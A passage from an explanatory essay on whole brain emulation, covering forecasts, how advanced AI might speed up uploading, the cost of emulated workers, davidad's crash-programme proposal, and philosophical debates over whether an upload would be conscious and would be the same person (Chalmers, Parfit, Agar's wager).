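Forecasts for emulation are much later than those for AI. Sandberg's model had a median of 2064, and Schons's range runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. By October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would produce the first human-level digital intelligence (*Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 2016). Their median date for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 0.5%.

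An estimate of 0.5% from 92 volunteers is imprecise, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Uploading would come first only if the slowest AI forecasts and the fastest emulation forecasts were both right, and if somebody spent tens of billions of dollars on emulation in the meantime.

### What advanced AI could do for uploading

The emulation forecasts mostly assume that people do the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum analysis, instead estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and quickly became superintelligent. The estimate is about six months if every step works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion, but more realistically over a year.

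AI would make tracing and proofreading neurons quick and almost free, and it could design better experiments and write better simulations. But technicians or robots would still have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block takes four or five days to process, mostly waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in.

To finish the scan in a year, the laboratory would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots that do the same jobs. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. With four times as much of everything, the scan would take three months. No amount of equipment would get it below several weeks, because the chemistry takes that long.

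Finding the rules by which neurons learn might take longer. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then preserve them and measure their molecules. Preserving a neuron kills it, so each one can be measured only once. Each batch also takes one to three months to mature. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, but a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

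AI could simulate the molecules instead. A simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could make simulation far cheaper, but they can't speed up real experiments that have to wait for neurons to grow.

The team would then have to test the whole process on mice. The analysis allows two months for each round of testing, which is optimistic. Some errors also take time to appear. For example, checking whether an emulated mouse forgets at the right rate over three months requires watching living mice for three months.

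So a year is closer to a minimum than a forecast. The estimate also assumes that whoever controls the AI wants to use it for uploading. Metaculus forecasters were far less hopeful in November 2025. They gave a 1% chance on *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), but a 65% chance that radical life-extension treatments would be widely available by the same point.

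### Whether the gains would multiply

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps that depend on one another. Chemistry and physics determine how long many of the steps take, the equipment is expensive, and some skills take years of laboratory practice to learn. A standard formula from computing shows how much the slow steps matter:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (slow share + fast share ÷ speed-up of the fast share).

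Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 80% of a twenty-year project a hundred times faster and does not speed up the rest. The project still takes just over four years. Making that 80% instantaneous would save only two more months.

Progress could be faster if AI also shrinks the slow share. Amodei (2024) suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific progress, including in neuroscience, into five to ten years. At that pace, the 38 years left until Sandberg's median of 2064 would shrink to two to four. Amodei expects physical limits to slow AI down, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* replies that nobody can confidently rule out ways to ease or get around most of those limits.

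That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know the minimum. An AI might replace a slow stain with a faster one, or find that most of the measurements are unnecessary, but somebody would still have to test either change on tissue.

Sandberg raises a different difficulty in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion of a crash programme for uploading. When a model disagrees with the living tissue, AI assistants can quickly check for mistakes in the software, the scan and the experiment. If they find none, the model may be missing something nobody has thought of, and there is no routine way to search for that. Sandberg also worries that researchers would keep adjusting the model until it fitted the data, which could hide the problem.

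A lag of a few years between advanced AI and uploading seems plausible if people seriously use the AI to develop uploading. That would be much sooner than in forecasts that assume no help from AI, but a few years is a long time when competing with software that improves every few months.

### Why spending now may save little time

Money spent on emulation today may not bring it forward by much if AI is going to do most of the work of developing it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the case where AGI is five years away. The field would spend roughly $250 million in that time, so an extra $100 million would be about 30% of the total. All of the field's work might save the AI one month, and the extra money would account for about nine days of that.

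The estimate is so low because, according to the analysis, AI will probably redo most of today's research better and faster, and people can't solve much of the main obstacle, the functional model, without AI.

The one-month figure is a guess, though, and could be too low. AI may become very good at analysis well before robots become good at laboratory work. In that case the AI would benefit from years of animal recordings, stains that people had already tested, and technicians who knew how to use them. Even so, $100 million seems unlikely to make a difference of many years.

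### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which engineers can scan brains and run them as software before anyone has built human-level AI from scratch. Hanson calls these emulations "ems".

In this world, cheap copying drives wages down. Suppose an emulated lawyer earns $50 an hour and runs on hardware that costs $1 an hour. Anyone with the file can profit by starting another copy, so people keep adding copies until the wage is close to $1. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and many are temporary copies made for a single task. The economy might double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. The era might last only a year or two, but to the ems it would feel like one or two thousand years. Biological people live on their investments in the em economy.

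The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's craziest claim, and Hanson defended it. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that Hanson is too optimistic about the investors, because ems clever enough to run the economy should also be able to take the investors' income. People would then die out unless the ems chose to support them. This is the displacement argument with uploads in place of AI, and it has the same gap, because greater intelligence doesn't decide who controls the courts and the police.

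The premise that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI has weakened more than any other since 2016. If AI comes first, an employer who wants a cheap digital worker can use it instead of scanning a person. Hanson's figure of a thousand times human speed also looks doubtful, because an emulation on current hardware might run at about five times human speed.

Much of the economics still holds if AI systems take the place of ems, because anyone with the file can copy them too.

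### The price of an emulated worker

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes 20,000 H100 chips as its central estimate for running one emulation and assumes that renting a chip costs $2 an hour:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 200 times as expensive when it runs at normal human speed. At five times human speed, the same chips produce five hours of thought for each hour of rent. Each hour of thought then costs $8,000, which is still 40 times the professional's rate.

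The cost would probably be higher, because a faithful emulation of a human brain would need to sleep. If it slept a third of the time and somebody had to pay for the chips throughout, each waking hour at normal speed would cost $60,000. Running an upload all year would cost about $350 million, so even most very rich people couldn't pay for it from their savings for long.

| Case | Chips | Price per hour of thought | Multiple of a $200 wage |
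|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, human speed | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 |
| Most weak synapses removed, human speed | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |
| Central estimate, five times human speed | 20,000 | $8,000 | 40 |
| The same, with chips ten times cheaper | 20,000 | $800 | 4 |
| Compressed to 100 chips, human speed | 100 | $200 | 1 |
| Compressed to one chip, human speed | 1 | $2 | 0.01 |

Cheaper chips would eventually make uploads affordable. Moravec relied on a trend of computing becoming a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. If that trend resumed, the price would match the professional's wage in about 11 years for a fast emulation and 15 years for one at human speed. These estimates may be optimistic, because emulations mainly need memory, which has been getting cheaper more slowly than processing.

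But cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, so they wouldn't help uploads compete with it. The analysis compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, an AI model can produce the text for less than ten cents. An emulation that spent three hours on it would cost $120,000. This comparison is unfair to the emulation because it counts only the memo's text, and a good model may do a lot of reasoning before it writes. Even if the model used a thousand times as many tokens, though, the emulation would still cost over a thousand times as much as the model.

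Compression could change the price much more. Developers can train a small neural network to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, and they might be able to train one to imitate an emulation. Carlsmith's central estimate suggests that one chip has enough computing power to do what a brain does. A person compressed that far would cost $2 an hour, less than any professional.

Nobody knows whether compression would preserve the person. Copying how someone responds over the next few seconds should be fairly easy. Copying how their beliefs and habits would change over years is harder, because the training data would have to come from running the full emulation for subjective years. Two years of experience at five times human speed would take nearly five months and cost about $140 million. The emulated person would have to live through those two years mainly to produce data. The compressed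 version would still only be a simulation, much like a language model trained on a diary.

Even a well-compressed upload would probably lose to AI at ordinary intellectual work. Evolution had to build the brain out of living cells, and much of the brain's activity serves the body, but engineers building AI can leave all of that out. An upload would do better at work that people want from one particular person, such as a new book by a novelist they already read, but there wouldn't be enough of this work to support most people.

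### Keeping pace by uploading or merging

Uploading someone wouldn't make them any cleverer. An uploaded mathematician running at five times normal speed could do five years' work in one, which would be an advantage over other mathematicians but wouldn't last long against AI. On the TasteVal test of research skill, the best model's efficiency has doubled about every three months, and at that rate a fivefold lead would disappear in about seven months.

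To keep up for longer, uploads would have to redesign themselves. Software is easier to edit than tissue, but someone still has to know what to change. Small changes in brain chemistry can already alter memory, mood and character, and making a person much more intelligent would require bigger ones. Developers of ordinary AI face a similar problem, but they can discard versions that go wrong, while an upload who experimented on copies of themselves would be discarding people.

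Kurzweil's alternative is to merge with machines gradually, starting with brain implants. According to Schons, implanted electrodes usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, or about one in 86 million. Better implants might let people use AI with less effort than typing, but the biological part of their thinking would be no faster.

If a task takes an hour of machine work and an hour of human judgement, making the machine a hundred times faster only cuts the total from two hours to just over one. A machine that could also supply the judgement might finish the whole task in about a minute. A firm would then keep the human only if they improved the result or the law required it.

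In the 2000s, teams of people and computers could beat chess programs playing alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, and a better connection between the player's brain and the computer wouldn't change that.

People could go further and replace parts of the brain with better ones. The resulting system might keep pace with AI, but only because the new parts did most of the thinking. The person's original abilities would matter less with each improvement. Merging with machines may still appeal to people who want to understand and enjoy more than they can now, but it works as a way to stay competitive only if the human part keeps contributing something the machine can't do better alone.

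### The case for a crash programme

The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed a crash programme that he thought might, with unlimited funding, produce human uploads before 2040. The hope was to upload trusted researchers and run them faster so they could work out how to make AI safe. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records his discussion of the plan with Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and the host, jacobjacob.

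The plan depends on Davidad's argument that a scan needs to capture only the shape of every neuron and the amounts of perhaps dozens of kinds of protein in its membrane. People can react in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for chemicals to travel farther than across the tiny gaps at synapses. The rest of the fast signalling must therefore be electrical, and electrical signals in neurons depend on the cell membrane. He estimated about a 70% chance that the membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle.

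He estimates that the microscopes needed to image a brain and spinal cord in ten years would cost $120 billion. Expanding the tissue elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres of gel. One microscope covering 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds to image it, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each.

X-rays from particle accelerators could cut this to about $3 billion for 300 X-ray stations, if the stations become ten times faster. But X-rays can't distinguish many proteins, so this plan works only if researchers can learn to predict the proteins from cell shapes, using smaller samples scanned both ways.

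To test the method, davidad would grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons in a dish. Researchers would record an organoid's activity, scan the organoid, and check whether the model reproduces the recording. This is a good test of the equations, but organoids have no childhood memories or trained habits, so the test can't show whether an emulation preserves them. Thiergart also warned that some processes may appear only in a whole brain.

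Commenters mainly objected that the argument about reaction times covers only fast thinking. Learning a new field takes weeks and changes the synapses. One participant imagined uploading a mathematics olympiad medallist on the way into the exam, without the ability to form lasting memories. The upload might well solve the problems, because the student did most of the learning beforehand. But it couldn't spend the next year mastering something new, as AI safety research requires.

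Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He didn't think uploading would save the world even if someone solved that problem, which was part of why he had stopped working on it.

Other commenters objected that the computers would cost too much and that AI would arrive before 2040. The discussion's estimate of 1.2 million chips for one upload now looks far too high, but the objection about timing has become stronger. A crash programme could still be worthwhile for medicine, or for people who hope to be uploaded eventually, but it is very unlikely to produce fast human researchers before advanced AI arrives.

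### Whether emulation research makes AI more dangerous

Some people who fear advanced AI think emulation research is harmful, even though a finished emulation would be useful. They expect researchers to understand parts of the brain, possibly including the rules by which neurons learn, years before they can emulate all of it. In the meantime, AI developers could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems that don't have human values.

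*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes AI built from the ground up, "neuromorphic" AI loosely based on the brain's principles, and whole brain emulation. In those terms, the fear is that a project aiming at emulation will produce neuromorphic AI on the way.

The research would be difficult to keep secret because it would need many specialists over many years. It would also be hard to copy the brain without understanding it, because a team would have to test small circuits and write down their rules to build a working model. If the team used machine learning to fill in the gaps, the model might become more capable without becoming more human.

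There is commercial interest in these discoveries. A company called Flourish has raised $500 million and wants to find the brain's core algorithm.

The forum analysis *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the effect of spending $100 million on emulation. It guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that the money would add about 7% to a year of relevant neuroscience:

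3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

By this estimate, the spending would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. The share for neuroscience is low because, although artificial neural networks began with an idea from the brain, the transformer and most other recent advances came from engineering and mathematics.

History is limited evidence here because the fear is about discoveries nobody has made yet. If Marblestone is right that the brain's built-in goals explain how children learn from so little data, a project that uncovered those goals could matter far more to AI than past neuroscience has. The risk therefore depends on the kind of research. Wiring maps alone seem fairly safe, while a general theory of how the brain learns would be very useful to AI developers. Emulation research also has less room to speed up AI if AI advances quickly without help from neuroscience.

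### Uploading during a pause in AI

Uploads would have more time to matter if governments stopped AI from advancing. Some people who worry about AI favour a worldwide pause, during which humanity would develop uploading or other ways to enhance human intelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes this as the best argument for investing in emulation, but still a weak one.

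Its argument is about timing. If the pause is secure, it makes little difference whether emulations arrive a few days sooner. If the pause is very fragile, it will collapse before they are ready. Extra speed helps only if the pause would otherwise have ended just before the emulations arrived. With a constant monthly risk of collapse *h*, a build time of *T* months and a saving of *d* months, the chance of that is roughly

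*h* × *d* × e^(−*hT*).

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it is about 0.9% for a twelve-month build and a saving of 0.3 months. The analysis then includes a chance of about 1% that such a pause happens and that emulations are useful during it. That estimate is little more than a guess, but the conclusion would change only if the true chance were much higher.

The length of the pause depends on when it starts. If governments stopped AI development after AI had become good enough to do the neuroscience, the pause might need to last only a few years. But very powerful AI would already exist, and governments would have to let it work on brains while preventing anyone from using it to build a successor. If they stopped development at the current level, the pause would have to last more than twenty years even on Schons's optimistic schedule, and longer for an emulation of a particular person.

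## Whether an upload would be the same person

Even if a company could faithfully emulate a person's brain, with all the memories intact, the two questions that Chalmers raises would remain: whether the upload would experience anything, and whether it would be that person or somebody new.

An upload could be fully conscious without being the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him down to the last molecule. The twin would presumably have the same kind of experiences, but if somebody shot Chalmers, he would be dead even if the twin were still alive.

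Neither question has an agreed answer. The argument that a person would survive uploading is strongest if the brain is replaced bit by bit, which nobody knows how to do. It is weaker for a destructive scan, which people expect to come first. This doubt is a good reason for a healthy person to refuse the scan, but a much weaker reason for someone with a month to live.

### The argument from replacing neurons

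Being conscious here means having experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling a toothache. Chalmers points out that someone could know every physical fact about a mouse and still wonder what it is like to be one, or whether it is like anything. No instrument detects experience, so people have to use theories to argue about what is conscious.

Functionalists think consciousness depends on what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. If functionalists are right, a good enough emulation would be conscious. Chalmers, who leans towards this view, admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience. But nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference between silicon and neurons that would explain why only neurons can.

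His main argument uses gradual replacement, in which devices take over from neurons one at a time. Each device sends exactly the signals that its neuron would have sent, so the rest of the patient's brain carries on as before. The patient talks and acts normally throughout, and goes on saying that they are conscious, until no neurons remain. Chalmers sees three possibilities for the patient's experience:

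1. It vanishes all at once. A single neuron, or some even smaller part, would then make the difference between a full mental life and none.
2. It fades. Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset is as red as ever.
3. It stays the same.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe, so he concludes that the experience stays. If it does, the fully electronic brain is conscious, and so is anything else with the same organisation. He thinks consciousness is like computing, because a simulated computer really does compute. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what the storm is made of.

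The fading case is less absurd than it sounds, because people with Anton syndrome, who are blind from brain damage, insist that they can see. Unlike Chalmers's patient, they walk into furniture, and the damage may affect their judgement. But the patient would pass every test whatever happened to their experience, because the devices preserve their behaviour. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) compares the patient to somebody with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. If machines can't think, the patient's mind would shrink in the same way, but the devices would compensate so well that the patient never noticed.

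So the patient's own testimony can't support the argument. The argument relies on our finding it incredible that such a massive loss could go unnoticed, which is reasonable but isn't proof. It also assumes that a device can copy everything about a neuron that matters to the rest of the brain.

### Theories that say an emulation would feel nothing

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against conscious computers. He imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by looking up the symbols in an English rule book. People outside would think that somebody in the room understood Chinese, but he would only be matching shapes. Searle argued that computers are in the same position. Functionalists often reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain can understand English even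 though no single neuron does.

Biological accounts tie consciousness to being alive. *only what is alive can be conscious* quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who writes that brains have "no sharp separation between 'mindware' and 'wetware'". A computer can run a program without changing its hardware, whereas a neuron's activity changes the neuron. If experience depends on the work that cells do to keep themselves alive, an emulation would only model that work, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. The fact that everything we know to be conscious is alive is weak evidence for this view, because until recently everything that could hold a conversation was alive too. Nobody has explained why staying alive should produce experience.

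Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. A camera sensor has millions of light detectors, but none affects the others. Cutting the sensor in half would not change how either half works, so its Φ is zero. Neurons in the cortex constantly affect one another, so their Φ should be high.

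Φ depends on the physical machine, not on the program. In an ordinary digital computer, each transistor responds to only a few others, so under the theory the machine is a collection of tiny fragments with almost no Φ. A perfect emulation on it would therefore have almost no experience. Chips wired together like a brain might be conscious. On this theory, Chalmers's patient could keep their experience while the devices stayed in the skull and lose it when a central computer took over their work, with no change in behaviour.

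Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that, under integrated information theory, a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a person, and Tononi accepted that implication. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain. Still, anyone who gives the theory a real chance of being right should care which hardware their upload would run on.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, a chapter of Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito's *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021). A calculation can run on silicon, gears or anything else with the right organisation, but blending requires a machine that can physically act on food. Piccinini points out that consciousness could be something the brain does and still be more like blending than calculating. In that case, an artificial brain would need the right physical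 ingredients to be conscious, and nobody knows what those are.

He also doubts that an ordinary simulation would be conscious even if consciousness is computation. In his view, the simulation produces a series of approximate descriptions of what the brain does, and carrying out the brain's own computations would probably take hardware built like neural circuits. This argument seems hasty. When a simulated neuron fires, real changes in the computer's memory cause further changes, so the simulation does more than describe the brain. But the program sets when each neuron is updated and runs them all on the same processors, so it isn't obvious that the causes are organised as they are in a brain. Functionalists need to say how closely a simulation's causal organisation has to match the brain's.

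Another objection comes from Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, who argues in *AIs are not people* that AI can never be conscious because its owners can copy it, reset it and run it again, whereas a living thing changes irreversibly and has "no pause button". The argument is about AI, but an upload would be software too.

People can come closer to being paused than this suggests. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes up. Inventing a machine that could duplicate living people would not make anyone stop being conscious. Belrose also argues that a thing's history can determine whether it is real or fake, as with banknotes. This counts more against a chatbot than against an upload, whose memories come from a living brain.

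Doubts about whether today's AI is conscious don't necessarily apply to uploads. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. A faithful emulation would have an architecture much closer to the brain's.

### What makes somebody the same person

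Two copies of a newspaper have the same content, but they are still two separate objects. Someone considering uploading wants to know whether the upload would be the same person in a stricter sense, meaning that the person who comes out of the procedure is the one who went in. Philosophers give three main kinds of answer.

On the *psychological* account, a later person is you if their memories, beliefs and character descend from yours in the right way. The account goes back to John Locke, who based it on memory. The lecture *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* retells an objection from Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging, and as an old general he remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the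 boy, yet the general isn't the boy, which is impossible. The usual fix is to require only a chain of overlapping memories. An upload could then lose some memories and still be the same person.

On the *bodily* account, you are a living human organism, and you last as long as it does. On the *brain-based* account, you last as long as enough of your brain keeps working.

Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, describes a choice on which the three accounts disagree. A patient is dying after a car crash. The doctors can scan the patient's brain and let the upload control a new body, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of the brain itself into a new body. On the psychological account, either procedure could save the patient, so the safer one is better. On the brain-based account, only the transplant could. On the bodily account, neither would work, because the patient's organism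 dies in both cases.

The table applies the accounts to four ways of uploading, assuming that the emulation is faithful and conscious.

| Case | Psychological | Brain-based | Bodily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan | Survival | Death | Death |
| Scan that leaves the original alive | Two candidates, so the account needs an extra rule | The original survives and the upload is somebody else | The original survives and the upload is somebody else |
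| Gradual replacement | Survival | Unclear | Survival only while the rest of the body lives |
| Emulation of a preserved brain | Survival after a gap | Death | Death |

On the brain-based account, it is unclear whether a person would survive having their brain cells gradually replaced with electronics. A brain already replaces most of its molecules over the years and remains the same brain, but whether it could also survive the change to electronics depends on whether a brain has to be biological.

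A preserved brain raises the further possibility that somebody might one day get the brain itself working again. Chalmers thinks this would be like waking from a long coma, and the brain-based account could accept it as survival. But he also imagines future technicians making several uploads from the preserved brain, with better and better scanners, before reviving it. Several people would then have a claim to be the one who died. (An imitation built only from somebody's writings has a much weaker claim.)

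### The branching argument

The main difficulty for the psychological account is that a scan is a file, so it can be run twice. For example, a technician could scan a woman's brain, destroying it in the process, and then start the same emulation on two computers.

1. Left and Right are equally good continuations of the woman. They have the same memories, from the same scan.
2. So if either of them is the woman, both are.
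3. If Left is the woman and Right is the woman, then Left is Right.
4. But Left isn't Right. Left can be learning Greek while Right is asleep, and switching one off leaves the other running.
5. So neither of them is the woman.

The third premise follows from the logic of identity, and the fourth is hard to deny. Someone who believes in souls could reject the second premise by saying that the woman's soul went to one of the two, though nobody could find out which. Otherwise the argument seems to work.

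So far the argument covers only cases with two uploads. To show that a single upload isn't the woman either, it needs the further premise that whether Left is the woman can't depend on whether somebody started Right in another building. Chalmers argues for the pessimistic view in the same way, but with a living original. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, it seems natural that the biological Dave is still Dave and keeps the house and the friends, while the digital one is a copy. If the digital one isn't Dave in that case, it is hard to see why destroying the biological Dave would turn it into him.

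One response is to accept that survival depends on whether there are rivals. On the *closest-continuer* theory, you are whichever later person continues you best, provided that there is no tie. If only Left is running, Left is the woman, but if Right is running too, neither is. This isn't a contradiction, since whether somebody is the tallest person in a room also depends on who else is there. But it means that a technician could end the woman's life by clicking "run" twice, and most of us don't think survival works that way.

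Piccinini argues the opposite. He holds that a mind survives a process only if the process can't leave more than one survivor. Simulation fails this test even if the technician makes only one upload, because the technician could have made two. He compares it to a photocopier that shreds the original, which still produces only a photocopy even if it makes just one.

The word "could" makes this rule stricter than it looks. Very early human embryos can split into identical twins. Most don't, and we wouldn't say they failed to survive their first week because they could have split. Piccinini could answer that splitting and ordinary growth are different processes, but running a file once and running it twice might be different processes too.

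### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped this debate, accepted that nobody can be identical to two people. He concluded that identity is not what we should care about.

Each half of the brain can support a good deal of mental life without the other. Suppose surgeons could move one half of a dying man's brain into a new body, and he woke up with his memories. Most people would say that he had survived. Now suppose they also moved the other half into a second body, with the same result. He can't be identical to both patients, but it would be strange to say that he died just because the second transplant also worked. Parfit argues that the man has the psychological connections to each patient that make ordinary survival worth wanting, and that whether we call either of them "him" matters much less.

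Piccinini objects that each patient would continue only half of the original mind, and that brain splitting preserves living tissue while uploading doesn't. The second objection is stronger, because Parfit's case shows at most that branching needn't be as bad as death, and someone who thinks the tissue matters can accept that and still refuse a scan.

Parfit has another argument that doesn't need branching. In the version the lecture quotes, scientists gradually replace someone's cells and change their memories. At one end of the range they change nothing, and at the other they produce a perfect replica of the film star Greta Garbo. The person at the far end clearly isn't the original, but it is hard to believe that at some exact percentage, replacing one more cell would make the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range, the question "Am I about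 to die?" has no answer. If he is right, the question of whether an upload is the same person may not have an answer either, even for someone who knows all the facts.

Parfit's view is harder to accept after the scan than before it. Suppose a man wakes from a scan that was meant to destroy his brain but didn't. The technician tells him that the upload is running well and offers to destroy his brain painlessly. On Parfit's view, the man would lose very little by accepting, since the upload lacks only the last few minutes of his life, and sedated patients often forget more than that. Yet hardly anyone would accept. Their refusal may be an evolved prejudice, or it may show that people care about something besides memory and character.

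### People as types

A novel is a *type*, and each printed copy is a *token* of it. If a person is also a type, the branching argument is no longer a problem, because Left and Right can both be tokens of the same woman without being identical to each other, just as two different books can both be *Middlemarch*.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, but that the leading theories of personal identity all assume a mind is one concrete thing. *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory* raises a similar objection. Its abstract says the main problem is the assumption that we could still tell one mind from another after reducing both to patterns, and ranks this above any doubt about whether machines can be conscious.

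The type view avoids the contradiction but has two serious problems. First, a type can survive the destruction of a token, as *Middlemarch* survives the burning of one copy. A woman about to have her brain destroyed might reasonably ask what happens to this token, and the survival of the type would be little comfort to her. Second, people change. Every copy of a novel has the same words, but a woman of fifty shares few of her memories with the girl of five she used to be, so it is unclear which pattern the type is supposed to be.

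### Replacing the brain slowly

Chalmers argues for the optimistic view by returning to gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If no single step ends his life, then after 100 months the fully electronic Dave is Dave too. Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave would survive it over years, he should survive it over hours, and then over seconds. It is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once, which amounts to instant destructive uploading, would be different in principle.

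Arguments from small steps can mislead. In the lecture's example, a benefactor gives a poor professor one cent every second. No single cent makes him rich, but after ten years he has $3.1 million. Dave might likewise be dying a little each month. Chalmers replies that the brain's ordinary turnover of matter would then be killing all of us, which few people believe.

He thinks the pessimist does better to accept gradual uploading but resist the final jump. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one at a time, most people would call it the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. Identity may depend on the intermediate stages. Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi, who also contribute to Clowes and colleagues' collection, similarly suggest that a person may not survive without following a continuous path through space and time. A scanned upload has no such path because it jumps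 from a skull to a data centre.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but much less sure about instant uploading. Piccinini calculates that replacing one neuron a second would take more than 3,000 years, so gradual uploading would need huge numbers of devices working at once.

Gradual replacement also wouldn't protect Dave for long. Once he is software, moving him to another computer normally means copying his file and deleting the original. If copying and deleting kills people, he might survive the 100 months of surgery but die the first time someone moved him to a new server.

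### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about uploading directly. The wording in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is "brain replaced by digital emulation", with survival and death as the choices. About 1,000 philosophers answered:

| Answer (accept or lean towards) | Uploading | Teletransporter |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Death | 54.2% | 40.1% |
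| Other | 18.4% | 24.8% |

The teletransporter destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter. This raises the same worry about identity as uploading, but the duplicate has an ordinary living brain, so there is less reason to doubt that it is conscious. The lower figure for uploading is probably due at least partly to doubts about digital minds. On another question, 39% said that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected the idea.

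Philosophers' answers depend heavily on their theories of personal identity. In a 2020 survey, 44% favored a psychological account, the most popular view, and 19% favored a biological one. Chalmers reports a smaller survey from 2009 in which 67% of those who held the psychological view said a person would survive teletransportation, compared with 12% of those who held the biological view.

The survey is a limited guide to the truth. Only 23% of the philosophers contacted completed it, most of them don't specialise in this subject, and the wording leaves open whether the replacement is gradual or all at once. But it does show that informed people disagree, so anyone who is certain about uploading, in either direction, should probably be less certain.

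### Agar's wager

Agar asks what a sensible person should do while the disagreement lasts. He calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after Pascal's argument for betting on the existence of God. Somebody who refuses to upload goes on living whoever is right about machine minds, and can still have any enhancements that leave the brain intact. Uploading gives a person a much longer life and greater intelligence if the optimists are right, but kills them if Searle is right. Agar thinks even a 20% chance of death makes uploading irrational.

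Waiting for the first uploads to report wouldn't help much. Agar points out that they would say they were conscious and had survived even if they felt nothing.

The 20% figure isn't enough by itself. Let *p* be the chance that the upload is conscious and is you, *U* the value of life as an upload, and *V* the value of the life you would otherwise have. If failure is worth nothing, uploading is the better bet when

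*p* × *U* > *V*, or *U* ÷ *V* > 1 ÷ *p*.

If *p* is 80%, life as an upload has to be only 1.25 times as good as the alternative, and enthusiasts promise far more than that.

Agar therefore has to argue that *U* isn't much larger than *V*. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He thinks enhancement is similar. Good health, a long life and a better memory would satisfy most of our present desires, and becoming a million times cleverer would add less than it seems. It might even be a loss, for example if an upgraded parent stopped caring about their children. He also expects medicine to extend life greatly before uploading arrives, which would make *V* very large.

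These points are reasonable for healthy people, and a less generous *p* strengthens them. Among the philosophers who chose survival or death in 2020, about a third chose survival. If we borrow that as a rough value for *p* and measure a life simply by its good years, the wager looks like this:

| Years left without uploading | Years needed as an upload if *p* is one-third | Years needed if *p* is 1% |
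|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 500 |
| One month | Three months | About 8 |
| None | Any | Any |

The argument fails for somebody who is about to die, because *V* is then close to zero. Agar accepts this exception for terminal illness but thinks it will rarely apply, because medicine will have made such illnesses rare by the time uploading exists. He may be right that these medical advances will come before uploading, but many people alive now will die before either arrives. A person whose brain is scanned only after death gives up no years of life.

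The essay *killed by bad philosophy* imagines people a century from now asking in disbelief why their grandparents refused to have their brains preserved and uploaded, and concluding that they died of ignorance and superstition. That is a fair complaint against a dying person who refuses only because they are certain it can't work, but not against doubters in general. The branching argument doesn't rely on superstition, and a healthy person who refuses a destructive scan may be weighing the risks and benefits correctly.

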